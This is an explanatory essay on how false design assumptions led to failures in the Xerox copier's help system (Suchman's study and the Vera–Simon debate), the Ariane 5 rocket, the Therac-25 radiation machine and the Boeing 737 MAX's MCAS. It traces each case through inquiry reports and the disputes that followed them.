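To copy a bound document, users had to raise the handler, place the page on the glass and slide the "document cover" over it to shield their eyes from the copier's light. The cover was inside a larger assembly, the Bound Document Aid. One pair could not tell which part the instruction meant and closed the whole assembly.

A bound document could not be copied with the assembly closed, so the program went back a step and displayed the instruction to open it. The pair assumed that the change of display meant they had succeeded. One of them noticed that the action had not matched the words ("I just banged it down"), but they carried on. By coincidence, closing the whole assembly was the only wrong action at that point that would have changed the display. An unchanged display might have made them look again.

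More than one pair got into this loop. One pair checked that they had followed all the instructions and concluded that the machine was about to make the copy by itself. When nothing happened, they reread the screen. The screen gave the purpose of raising the handler as letting the user place the document on the glass, and they took this to mean that the machine had found their document badly placed. The machine had no sensor that could have detected this. Their mistake still led them to repeat the steps, and on a later attempt one of them noticed the word "slide" and found the right cover. Another pair returned to the opening questions and selected Help, but the designers had written that help to explain the questions, so it didn't cover the loop.

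Suchman traces these misreadings to habits people bring from conversation. If the other person moves on, people assume their last answer was acceptable, and if the other person is silent, they assume they still have something to do. They take a repeated request to mean they should either do the thing again or correct it. These habits often helped. For example, one pair, told to take their copies from the output tray, emptied the document handler instead. After 15 seconds without a change, they looked at the screen again and found the right tray. But in conversation nobody goes back to an earlier request because the listener has accidentally undone the result, so the users had no habit that would help them recognize a loop.

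The same habits could make users see an error where there was none. A pair who wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document thought the job had failed when only one copy came out. It was the loose master copy that the plan required. An earlier screen had explained this, but they had evidently not taken it in. When the machine displayed the next step, they could not see how it would produce the other four copies. Later they waited 11 seconds for those copies to appear, then guessed that they should repeat the whole procedure five times.

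A person teaching the job would have had several chances to notice such mistakes. Suchman reviews earlier research, including Julie Burke's 1982 comparison of ways to teach someone to assemble a toy water pump. Instructors in the room gave minimal descriptions and then watched what the apprentice did. On the telephone, they listened for the apprentice to confirm or repeat the instruction. Instructors who used writing or a tape could do neither, and tended to describe too much as they tried to prevent every possible difficulty. The copier's designers were in much the same position as the instructors who used writing or a tape, except that the copier had a few sensors. The copier also had no way to request outside help, as a robotaxi can by sending a question to remote staff.

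The tapes are good evidence that these failures happened and of how they developed, but not of how common they were. Suchman does not state how many people took part, and her transcripts come from at most eight tapes. She picked tasks that she expected to cause difficulty, on one machine, with people who had never used it. She did not compare the help system with printed instructions or a human helper, so it may have been an improvement on what Xerox had before. Most of the trouble might also have disappeared by a user's third visit to the copier. She decided against a controlled experiment because researchers would first need a description of what they meant to vary, which is a reasonable argument for starting with close observation.

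### What a plan does

The help system's designers had adopted a view common in cognitive science, the study of the mind as a processor of information. On this view, people act by forming a plan and carrying it out, so understanding an action requires identifying the plan behind it. Suchman argues that a plan is a resource people use, along with whatever else they find in front of them, and does not determine what they do. A shopper with a list still has to find the shelves, choose an order for the aisles and decide between brands. Similarly, copier users who were instructed to slide the document cover left still had to find the cover. The designers had left that job to the user, much as the designers in Bainbridge's paper left operators the tasks they could not automate.

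Suchman opens the report with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. Suchman holds that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. She calls this dependence on circumstances "situated action".

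Suchman argues that even when everything goes according to plan, carrying out the plan takes abilities that it does not and could not specify. She made this point in "Talk with Machines, Redux", an essay in Interface Critique's *Depth of Field* (2021), to correct readers, who often took her to mean that people sometimes follow their plans and sometimes have to improvise.

The copier study supports part of this claim by showing that people worked hard to connect written instructions with an unfamiliar machine, and that some of them failed. Duguid adds a second case from Xerox, Julian Orr's research on the company's repair technicians. They kept up the appearance of following the official instructions because their employer expected it, but had to improvise when they met faults that the instructions did not cover. Their improvising hid from the company how inadequate the instructions were.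 Neither study could settle by observation whether a plan could ever specify everything. The argument against that possibility is that any instruction has to be applied in a particular place and time, and further instructions about how to apply it would need applying too.

### The dispute with Vera and Simon

By the early 1990s, "situated action" had become a label for several related positions in artificial intelligence and psychology. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, criticized the whole group, including Suchman. They understood its members to claim that planning and internal representations are irrelevant to everyday activity, and that no one can explain such activity with a physical symbol system. A physical symbol system, as they defined it, stores patterns that stand for things, changes them in response to its senses and uses them to control its actions. Computers are physical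 symbol systems, and Vera and Simon thought people are too.

That definition doesn't require a fixed plan. Vera and Simon pointed out that a symbol system can respond to what it senses without planning at all, or alternate constantly between perceiving, thinking and acting. They accepted that its picture of a real scene will be highly incomplete and may be wrong. As evidence, they cited 35 years of programs that had simulated parts of human thinking, including some that coped with complex surroundings under time pressure. They also argued that the programs their opponents gave as examples of situated action worked by manipulating symbols. They considered studies of how people actually use computers complementary to their own approach. The people they thanked included Suchman, for comments on a draft, and Allen Newell, who had found the copier so difficult.

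Suchman's five-page answer, *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993), appeared in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. She maintains that she never offered situated action as an alternative to planning. Duguid defends her on the same ground, arguing that her critics made her claim easy to dismiss by treating it as a denial that people use plans, when she was asking how people put them into practice. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, another reply in that issue, attacked the premise about symbols. He called it a category error to suppose that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and read. *Situated cognition*, an appraisal of the debate, credits Vera and Simon in its abstract with rebutting many of the claims, but holds that they overlooked an important reading of the situated argument.

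The copier's failures don't settle the disagreement between Suchman and Vera and Simon. The copier was a symbol system with very few sensors and no memory of what its users had already done, and one with better information might not fail in the same way. But Vera and Simon's argument doesn't help a designer whose machine receives the same signal from one page as from three.

Suchman's essay in Interface Critique includes a 1986 talk in which she compared the copier with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had observed that it depended on concealing its lack of understanding, and that a program able to converse effectively would have to reveal when it had misunderstood. In an afterword for the 2021 publication, Suchman maintained that her original argument still held and that there had been "notably little progress" toward machines capable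 of social interaction. She urged designers to work with the differences between people and machines rather than disguise them.

ChatGPT was released a year later. Chatbots can now ask what a user means and correct a misunderstanding, so her assessment of progress is out of date. If someone typed in the question about four copies of the first page, a current model would probably explain that the other two pages should have gone in as well. But the pair at the copier asked each other that question, and a chatbot connected only to the same sensors would not have received it.

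## Software reused in a new machine: Ariane 5 and Therac-25

Some of the assumptions in Xerox's copier were false from the first day, but an assumption can also hold for years and fail only when engineers put the same software into a different machine. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its first Ariane 5 rocket this way on June 4, 1996. The rocket's navigation unit, particularly its software, was practically the same as one then flying on the older Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off from Kourou, in French Guiana, the unit and its identical backup shut down, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the loss at about $370 million. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry board, traced the failure to a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off.

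### From an old countdown to an explosion

The navigation unit, called an inertial reference system, uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and motion. Before launch, its alignment function finds which way is down and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation. The function assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place. Alignment takes 45 minutes or more.

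Ariane 4's unit switched to flight mode nine seconds before ignition. Stopping the countdown just after that would have forced controllers to repeat the alignment, and they might have missed a short launch window. So, more than ten years before the accident, engineers set the alignment function to keep running for 50 seconds after the switch, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

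Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change a program that worked. Ariane 5's unit switched to flight mode three seconds before the ignition command, so the alignment function ran until 47 seconds after the command, about 40 seconds into the flight.

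The assumption that the rocket was standing still had also been false for about 40 seconds of each Ariane 4 flight with this type of unit. The function treated the rocket's movement as error in its own sensors. This did no harm on Ariane 4, because nobody needed the results by then and the numbers stayed small enough to store. On Ariane 5, one of them did not:

1. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the software in the backup unit tried to convert the number to a smaller format. The number did not fit, the processor registered an error, and the unit shut down.
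2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the nozzles of the two boosters, and then of the main engine, to their extreme positions. This was a correction for a change of direction that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. At about 39 seconds, the force of the air tore the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

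Searchers recovered both units, and investigators read the circumstances of the error from the units' memories and reproduced the failure in a simulation. Few people have disputed this sequence of events since, but they have disagreed a good deal about what to blame for it.

### Why the number fit on Ariane 4

The number that grew too large was the horizontal bias, or BH. The alignment function calculated it from the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed, to indicate how precise the alignment was. The software stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

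Ariane 5 accelerated faster and followed a different early path, on which horizontal velocity built up five times as quickly. FlightGlobal reported a horizontal velocity of 60 meters per second at 30 seconds after the ignition command, which implies about 12 for Ariane 4. The board's public report gives no values for BH, but a rough calculation is possible if BH rose in proportion to horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. At the same point in an Ariane 4 flight:

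**BH ≈ 32,767 ÷ 5 ≈ 6,550**

To reach the limit, Ariane 4 would have had to increase its horizontal velocity fivefold in the ten seconds or so before its alignment function stopped. Ariane 5 failed about ten seconds before the danger would have passed, since its alignment function was due to switch off at 47 seconds.

### Why the conversion had no protection

Programmers can protect a conversion by checking the number first or by specifying what should happen if it does not fit. Such checks take processor time, and the engineers had set a limit of 80% on the unit's workload. They examined every operation that could cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they judged that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry board, gave a slightly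 different account in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020), saying that the programmers had first included a guard and then removed it to reduce the load.

Several companies made this decision jointly and also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain knowledge (K) included the claim that BH would always fit into 16 bits, and nobody could have discovered from the specification (S) that the new rocket made this claim false. The source code contained no explanation for leaving BH unprotected. Lions found that the volume of documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

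Nuseibeh (1997) argues in *Ariane 5* that the decision was correct when the engineers made it, because their main concern was the workload, but became wrong when the requirements changed. On this view, the mistake was assessing the risk only once.

The calculation may have lost its purpose even before Ariane 5. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005), citing a later paper by O'Halloran, explains that Ariane 4's original unit had mechanical gyroscopes. Engineers then designed a new unit with laser gyroscopes and rewrote the quick realignment software in another programming language, Ada. The board's best guess was that the failed calculation had made sense only for the mechanical version. Ladkin concludes that the engineers had reused old requirements rather than old code. That fairly describes how the calculation got into the new unit, but Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 then shared the rewritten software, so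 the engineers carried the assumption forward twice.

### Two units with one design

A spare unit protects against random faults. If each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. A design error in both units removes that independence. Ariane 5's two units ran the same software during the same flight, so the condition that stopped one also stopped the other.

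The specification required a unit to report any software error, record the circumstances and shut down its processor. This is sensible if a broken part caused the error and a working spare is available. On Ariane 5, the rule shut down two healthy units. The Apollo lander's computer could restart after an overload and resume its essential jobs, but an inertial unit cannot easily recover after a shutdown because the rocket's attitude is too difficult to recalculate in flight. Lions recommended that such sensors keep sending their best estimates. This would probably have saved the flight, because the calculation that failed did not affect the attitude calculation.

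Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, examined what redundancy could have achieved. If faulty units may send wrong data rather than go silent, the main computer needs more than 2*f* units to outvote *f* faulty ones, so it needs three to tolerate one fault. But a third unit with the same design would have shut down too. Le Lann argued that engineers must either prove that the shared design is free of such faults or use units with different designs. Different designs might not have helped either, because a second team given the same specification, without the Ariane 5 trajectory, might also have chosen 16 bits.

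Le Lann also argued that the main computer should have passed the diagnostic data to a separate task for error messages. This would have prevented the false correction, but the rocket would still have been lost because it no longer had any information about its attitude.

### The tests that engineers left out

Engineers rigorously tested the unit's resistance to environmental conditions, some harsher than any expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done this on the ground by rotating it on a turntable and feeding in simulated accelerometer signals. Lions says this test would have exposed the fault, and that nobody ran it mainly because the specification lacked the trajectory data.

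The project had another opportunity at a simulation facility, where engineers ran complete flights with the intended trajectory, with deviations from it and with equipment failures. Many of the parts in these simulations were real, but software models stood in for the two inertial units. The engineers had originally planned to include the real units. In 1992 they changed their minds, for four reasons:

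- They considered the units fully qualified by the tests at equipment level.
- The electronics that would generate the test signals were not precise enough to check the navigation software.
- They could simulate failures of the unit only with a model.
- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

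The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed one purpose of the simulation, to check the whole system for its new use. Engineers could have established the precision of the navigation by analysis and accepted a less precise simulation. The first argument was the weakest, since it relied on the equipment tests to cover the unit's behavior in flight, and those tests omitted the trajectory because the specification did.

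After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the trajectory of the lost flight, and it failed in the same way. An engineer could have found the failure by running that test before the flight, without suspecting BH or even knowing that the alignment function was still running. But the reviews depended on somebody asking about the right problem among thousands of potential ones.

### The dispute over contracts

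Investigators had found the faulty conversion, but software engineers disagreed about how to prevent the next one. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the loss a "reuse specification error". Their remedy was to attach a contract to every piece of software that others might reuse. A contract has a precondition, which states what must be true before the software runs, and a postcondition, which states what will be true afterwards. Meyer had designed a programming language, Eiffel, in which programmers write these conditions as part of the code and a computer can check them. For the Ariane conversion, they proposed this precondition:

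**horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias**

Jézéquel and Meyer called reuse without a contract "sheer folly" and thought a contract would probably have prevented the crash. Engineers could have switched on automatic checks during testing and might have caught the error. They could also have left the checks on in flight, though limits on processor time made this unlikely. Above all, reviewers would have seen the condition in the code and compared it with the new rocket.

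Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, examined these claims in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). The programmers had considered an excessive BH improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. If they had, they might have written it wrongly, as Jézéquel and Meyer did. Their example converts one integer to another, but the Ariane software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the error would have occurred before the check. The example also sets no lower limit, though a number below −32,768 would have caused the same failure.

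The correct maximum isn't obvious either, because programmers often scale a quantity before storing it as an integer. In one of Garlington's examples, a program spreads values from −25 to 25 over the entire 16-bit range, so that 20 becomes 26,214. The correct maximum before scaling is then 25, and a limit of 32,767 would allow values that don't fit in 16 bits once scaled.

Garlington's strongest objection is that a reviewer at the company that made the unit could not have compared the precondition with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the specification did not include it. A reviewer at the main contractor could have obtained the trajectory data, but that company had helped decide to leave it out. Tests that used the wrong conditions would not have triggered automatic checks. In flight, a violated precondition would have raised an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down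 after any exception. Garlington preferred a test of the complete system, which would have found the fault without any change of programming language.

The two sides moved closer in the discussion that followed. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, agreed that Ariane was a good example of why components need complete statements of their requirements, but found the claim that Eiffel would have prevented the loss "entirely unconvincing". On the web page that collected these comments, Jézéquel replied that the important thing was to check a component's specification before using it in a new setting, and that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary.

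The inquiry supports that more modest position. Lions noted that the unit's specification omitted the limits its design imposed, and said that requiring those limits to be stated would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. But the evidence for the stronger claim is poor. Jézéquel and Meyer described the analysis behind the unprotected conversion as correct for Ariane 4, while Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in it. If the engineers did not compare BH with a flight path when they decided to leave the conversion unprotected, there is little reason to expect that a line of code would have led a later team to do so.

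Le Lann would have given the responsibility to systems engineers instead of programmers. The range of BH depends on the rocket's speed, which is a matter of physics, and a hardware circuit with the same undersized storage would also have destroyed the rocket. Le Lann wanted systems engineers to list every quantity shared with the outside world, obtain its range from the customer and prove the design adequate before anyone built it. This directly addresses the missing trajectory, but it depends on the list being complete.

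ESA's board recommended that engineers turn off the alignment function at lift-off, include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and search all flight software for implicit assumptions about the values it would receive. Furniss reported in *Flight International* in 1996 that the new measures could cost up to $320 million.

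### The safety devices missing from the Therac-25

The board criticized a view among Ariane's engineers that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be faulty. A decade earlier, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had taken a similar view of the software in its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from public documents because no official body had investigated them fully.

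The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it struck the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all the hardware safeguards. Both machines used software that had evolved from that of an even older model, the Therac-6.

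One fault appeared when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons while the beam stayed at the strength for X-rays. This fault gave two patients in Tyler, Texas, fatal overdoses in 1986.

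After those accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. When students there entered settings in unusual ways, the machine had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers. Its protective circuits had kept the beam off, so the fault had looked like a nuisance. Years of safe treatment with the Therac-20 were therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, and gave no assurance that the software would be safe without them.

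AECL had analyzed the Therac-25's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysts left out any programming errors that remained after testing. They attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and random disturbances, and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion without justifying the figure. Ariane's engineers likewise planned for random breakdowns but not for design errors.

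The last known overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, involved another number too large for its storage. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a variable and checked the position of the equipment whenever the variable was not zero. The variable had only eight bits, so it returned to zero after 255, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes, and the beam came on at full strength without the target in place.

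Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. In most computer-related accidents, they wrote, the fault lay in the software's requirements, as it later did on Ariane 5. Correcting the two coding errors would still have left the machine with too little independent protection against further errors. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson warned that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

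## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

Ariane 5's engineers relied on a false assumption about the size of a number, and two decades later Boeing's engineers relied on one about pilots. The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first certified in 1967. The MAX entered service in May 2017, and two crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157.

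In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to keep pushing the nose down. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and had rated the danger as moderate because it expected pilots to recognize the problem and respond at once.

### What MCAS did

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), these engines tended to raise the nose. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) explained that this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few unusual conditions, such as the approach to a stall. MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the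 nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for the middle of the aircraft's speed range. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS to also improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall at low speed. A stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it farther to get the same result, which gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. Boeing had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and left the safety classification of MCAS unchanged.

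Pilots trim an aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer until they no longer have to push or pull on the column to hold the nose steady. In the version Boeing delivered, MCAS worked alongside the pilot's trimming as follows:

1. It became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the angle-of-attack sensor it was using gave a reading above a threshold. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS did not compare them.
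2. It moved the stabilizer to lower the nose. On the accident flights, the first movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds.
3. If the reading then fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back.
4. If the pilot used the trim switches on the control wheel, it stopped. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it lowered the nose again.

The last step made sense if the angle really was too high, but with a false reading that stayed high, MCAS would start again after every correction. Each command moved the stabilizer further from its current position, so the movements added up unless the pilot fully reversed each one. The FAA found that after several of these movements, a crew could not hold the nose up with the elevators, the hinged surfaces that the column controls.

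### How an assumption about pilots set the standard for the hardware

To certify an airliner, a manufacturer lists the ways its systems can fail and classifies each failure by its effect, which determines how rare the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules, defines three main classes, which manufacturers were already using when Boeing designed the MAX. The last column of the table below applies each class's limit to a fleet that flies a million hours a year, or about 330 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each.

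| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | In a fleet flying a million hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a year |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a workload too heavy for the crew to perform reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 years |
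| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure | 1 in 1,000 years |

Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. It told the NTSB that it had relied on assumptions about pilots, including these four:

- Pilots readily recognize an unwanted control movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
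- Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the column, by trimming again or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots follow the procedures they have memorized in training.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The FAA's guide to flight testing told manufacturers to assume that pilots would trim away such forces immediately, so the forces would not last for "any significant duration". Boeing concluded that pilots would recognize a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, a failure for which they already had a checklist. It expected them to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot, disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches, and trim the aircraft by hand.

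A rough calculation shows how much the "major" class demanded of pilots. Suppose MCAS activates by mistake at the highest rate permitted for a major failure, and crews who do not recover lose the aircraft. To keep such losses within the limit for catastrophic failures, the share of crews who fail to recover can be no higher than:

**(1 in 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 in 100,000) = 1 in 10,000**

Nobody had a good way to check whether crews were that reliable. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

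If Boeing had assumed that many crews would respond late or wrongly, it would have had to use a more severe class. In the "hazardous" class, the permitted rate would have been 100 times lower. In the "catastrophic" class, Boeing could not have let one faulty sensor activate MCAS. The four assumptions were part of the domain knowledge (K) in Zave and Jackson's formula, and they also determined how reliable the machine had to be.

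### What Boeing tested

Boeing tested how pilots would respond in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that the test concerned the response to this movement, regardless of its cause, so the engineers did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

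In a real MAX, a faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither the simulator test nor the stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included any of these. Pilots in the simulator had one problem with obvious symptoms, while the accident crews had several alarms at once, including a stall warning, which would normally be a reason to lower the nose. The test therefore gave little evidence about whether a crew would pick out the stabilizer as the most urgent problem.

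Investigators had seen difficulties of this kind before. After Air France flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew work out that the airspeed probes were blocked.

Boeing also had a warning that pilots might respond slowly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The test shows that the failure's correct hazard classification depended on how quickly pilots respond, although one slow response does not show how long they usually take.

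The usual assumption about how quickly pilots respond to a fault came from guidance for flight tests. To make a test realistic, FAA guidance has test pilots wait before they correct a simulated fault, typically one second for recognizing it and up to three for reacting. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, quotes the findings of a joint review of the MAX's certification by the FAA and aviation authorities from other countries. The reviewers thought manufacturers were using this guidance to assume that pilots in service would respond correctly within four seconds. But unlike airline pilots on a routine flight, who are not expecting a fault, test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it.

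The reviewers found no studies to support the four-second assumption. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. Those pilots may have had less training than airline crews, so a NASA study of working airline pilots is better evidence. The airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

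The fourth assumption, about training, was also weak for MCAS. The House committee found that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS and had removed references to it. Pilots could still use the runaway stabilizer checklist, but they had to recognize that it applied to a function they had never heard of.

### Three crews with the same fault

On the flight before Lion Air 610, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's stick shaker stayed on for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds, and they raised it again with the trim switches. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim motor. When he turned it back on,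 the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The crew of Lion Air 610 had the same 20-degree difference and the same alarms. They asked an air traffic controller for their altitude and speed. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches but did not fully reverse the last few. The switches worked to the end, so the crew had evidently not cut off the electric motor.

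On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after liftoff, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. About three seconds later, the captain trimmed the nose partway back up. MCAS activated again five seconds after he finished. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them to turn off the trim motor. This stopped MCAS, but they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief movements of the electric trim, which suggests someone had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft began its final dive.

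The pilots on all three flights did part of what Boeing had assumed by trimming against the unwanted movement, but MCAS activated again five seconds after they stopped. Boeing had also expected a continuous movement that pilots would recognize as a runaway stabilizer. Each MCAS movement lasted at most about 10 seconds and stopped when the pilot trimmed, so a crew could reasonably think they had corrected it. The NTSB concluded that the responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions.

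### The case for pilot error and poor maintenance

Some investigators thought that accounts of the accidents gave too little weight to the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian authorities left US comments out of their final report on flight 302, and the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing those comments itself. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

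The first Lion Air crew's safe landing supports this argument by showing that pilots could control a MAX with the fault. The Ethiopian crew also had information that neither Lion Air crew had. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA had ordered an expanded runaway stabilizer procedure for cases where an angle-of-attack sensor was faulty. It described the repeated nose-down movements and included an instruction to leave the cutout switches set for the rest of the flight. If the Ethiopian crew turned the motor back on, as the flight recorder data suggest, they did not follow that instruction.

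Maintenance contributed to the Lion Air accident. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. They could not establish whether airline staff had properly performed the post-installation test that should have caught the error. After the earlier flight, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for a pressure difference. These symptoms suggested a fault in the instruments more than in the stabilizer. The House committee counted at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor.

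But the maintenance errors do not explain why a sensor fault could cause MCAS to overpower a crew, or the Ethiopian accident, in which a sensor failed suddenly after takeoff. The alert meant to tell pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not help either. It was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

A safety assessment has to predict how pilots in general will respond, not just whether a good crew could recover. On the earlier calculation, the "major" class allowed for about one crew in 10,000 to fail, but two of the three crews lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but if crews failed independently one time in 10,000, the chance of at least two failures among three would be about 3 in 100 million. Even if both accident crews made serious mistakes, those mistakes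 are evidence that Boeing had classified the failure wrongly.

The Ethiopian accident also tested the FAA's first remedy, which had again relied on pilots. In December 2018 the FAA formally assessed the risk of another crash and allowed the MAX to keep flying. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a later review of the FAA's method, which Congress ordered and a National Academies panel carried out. The panel recommended 13 improvements, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with it.

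A full account of the accidents should therefore include the pilots' actions and the sensor repair, just as an account of the Warsaw accident should include the crew's speed and the tailwind. The evidence is much weaker that the pilots' actions and the repair explain the accidents instead of the aircraft's design. The FAA took a similar position in its 2020 review. It noted that airlines' maintenance and the effectiveness of pilot training might have contributed, but it left those subjects to other organizations and required changes to the aircraft.

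### What changed in the aircraft

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and cleared it to fly again on November 18, 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS and several things around it:

| Before the accidents | After the changes |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time | It compares both and rejects a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| It could lower the nose repeatedly while the reading stayed high | It can do so only once until the angle becomes low again, whatever the pilot does with the trim switches |
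| Successive movements could overpower the elevators | A limit stops the stabilizer while pilots still have enough control through the column |
| The sensor disagreement alert worked only with an optional display | The alert works on every MAX |
| Pilots relied on the existing checklists and training | Boeing wrote or revised eight procedures, and pilots take special training |
| A repair shop could return a miscalibrated sensor to service | The repair manual requires a final independent check |

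The FAA also changed its design requirements so that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This removes the assumption about response times instead of replacing four seconds with a longer figure.

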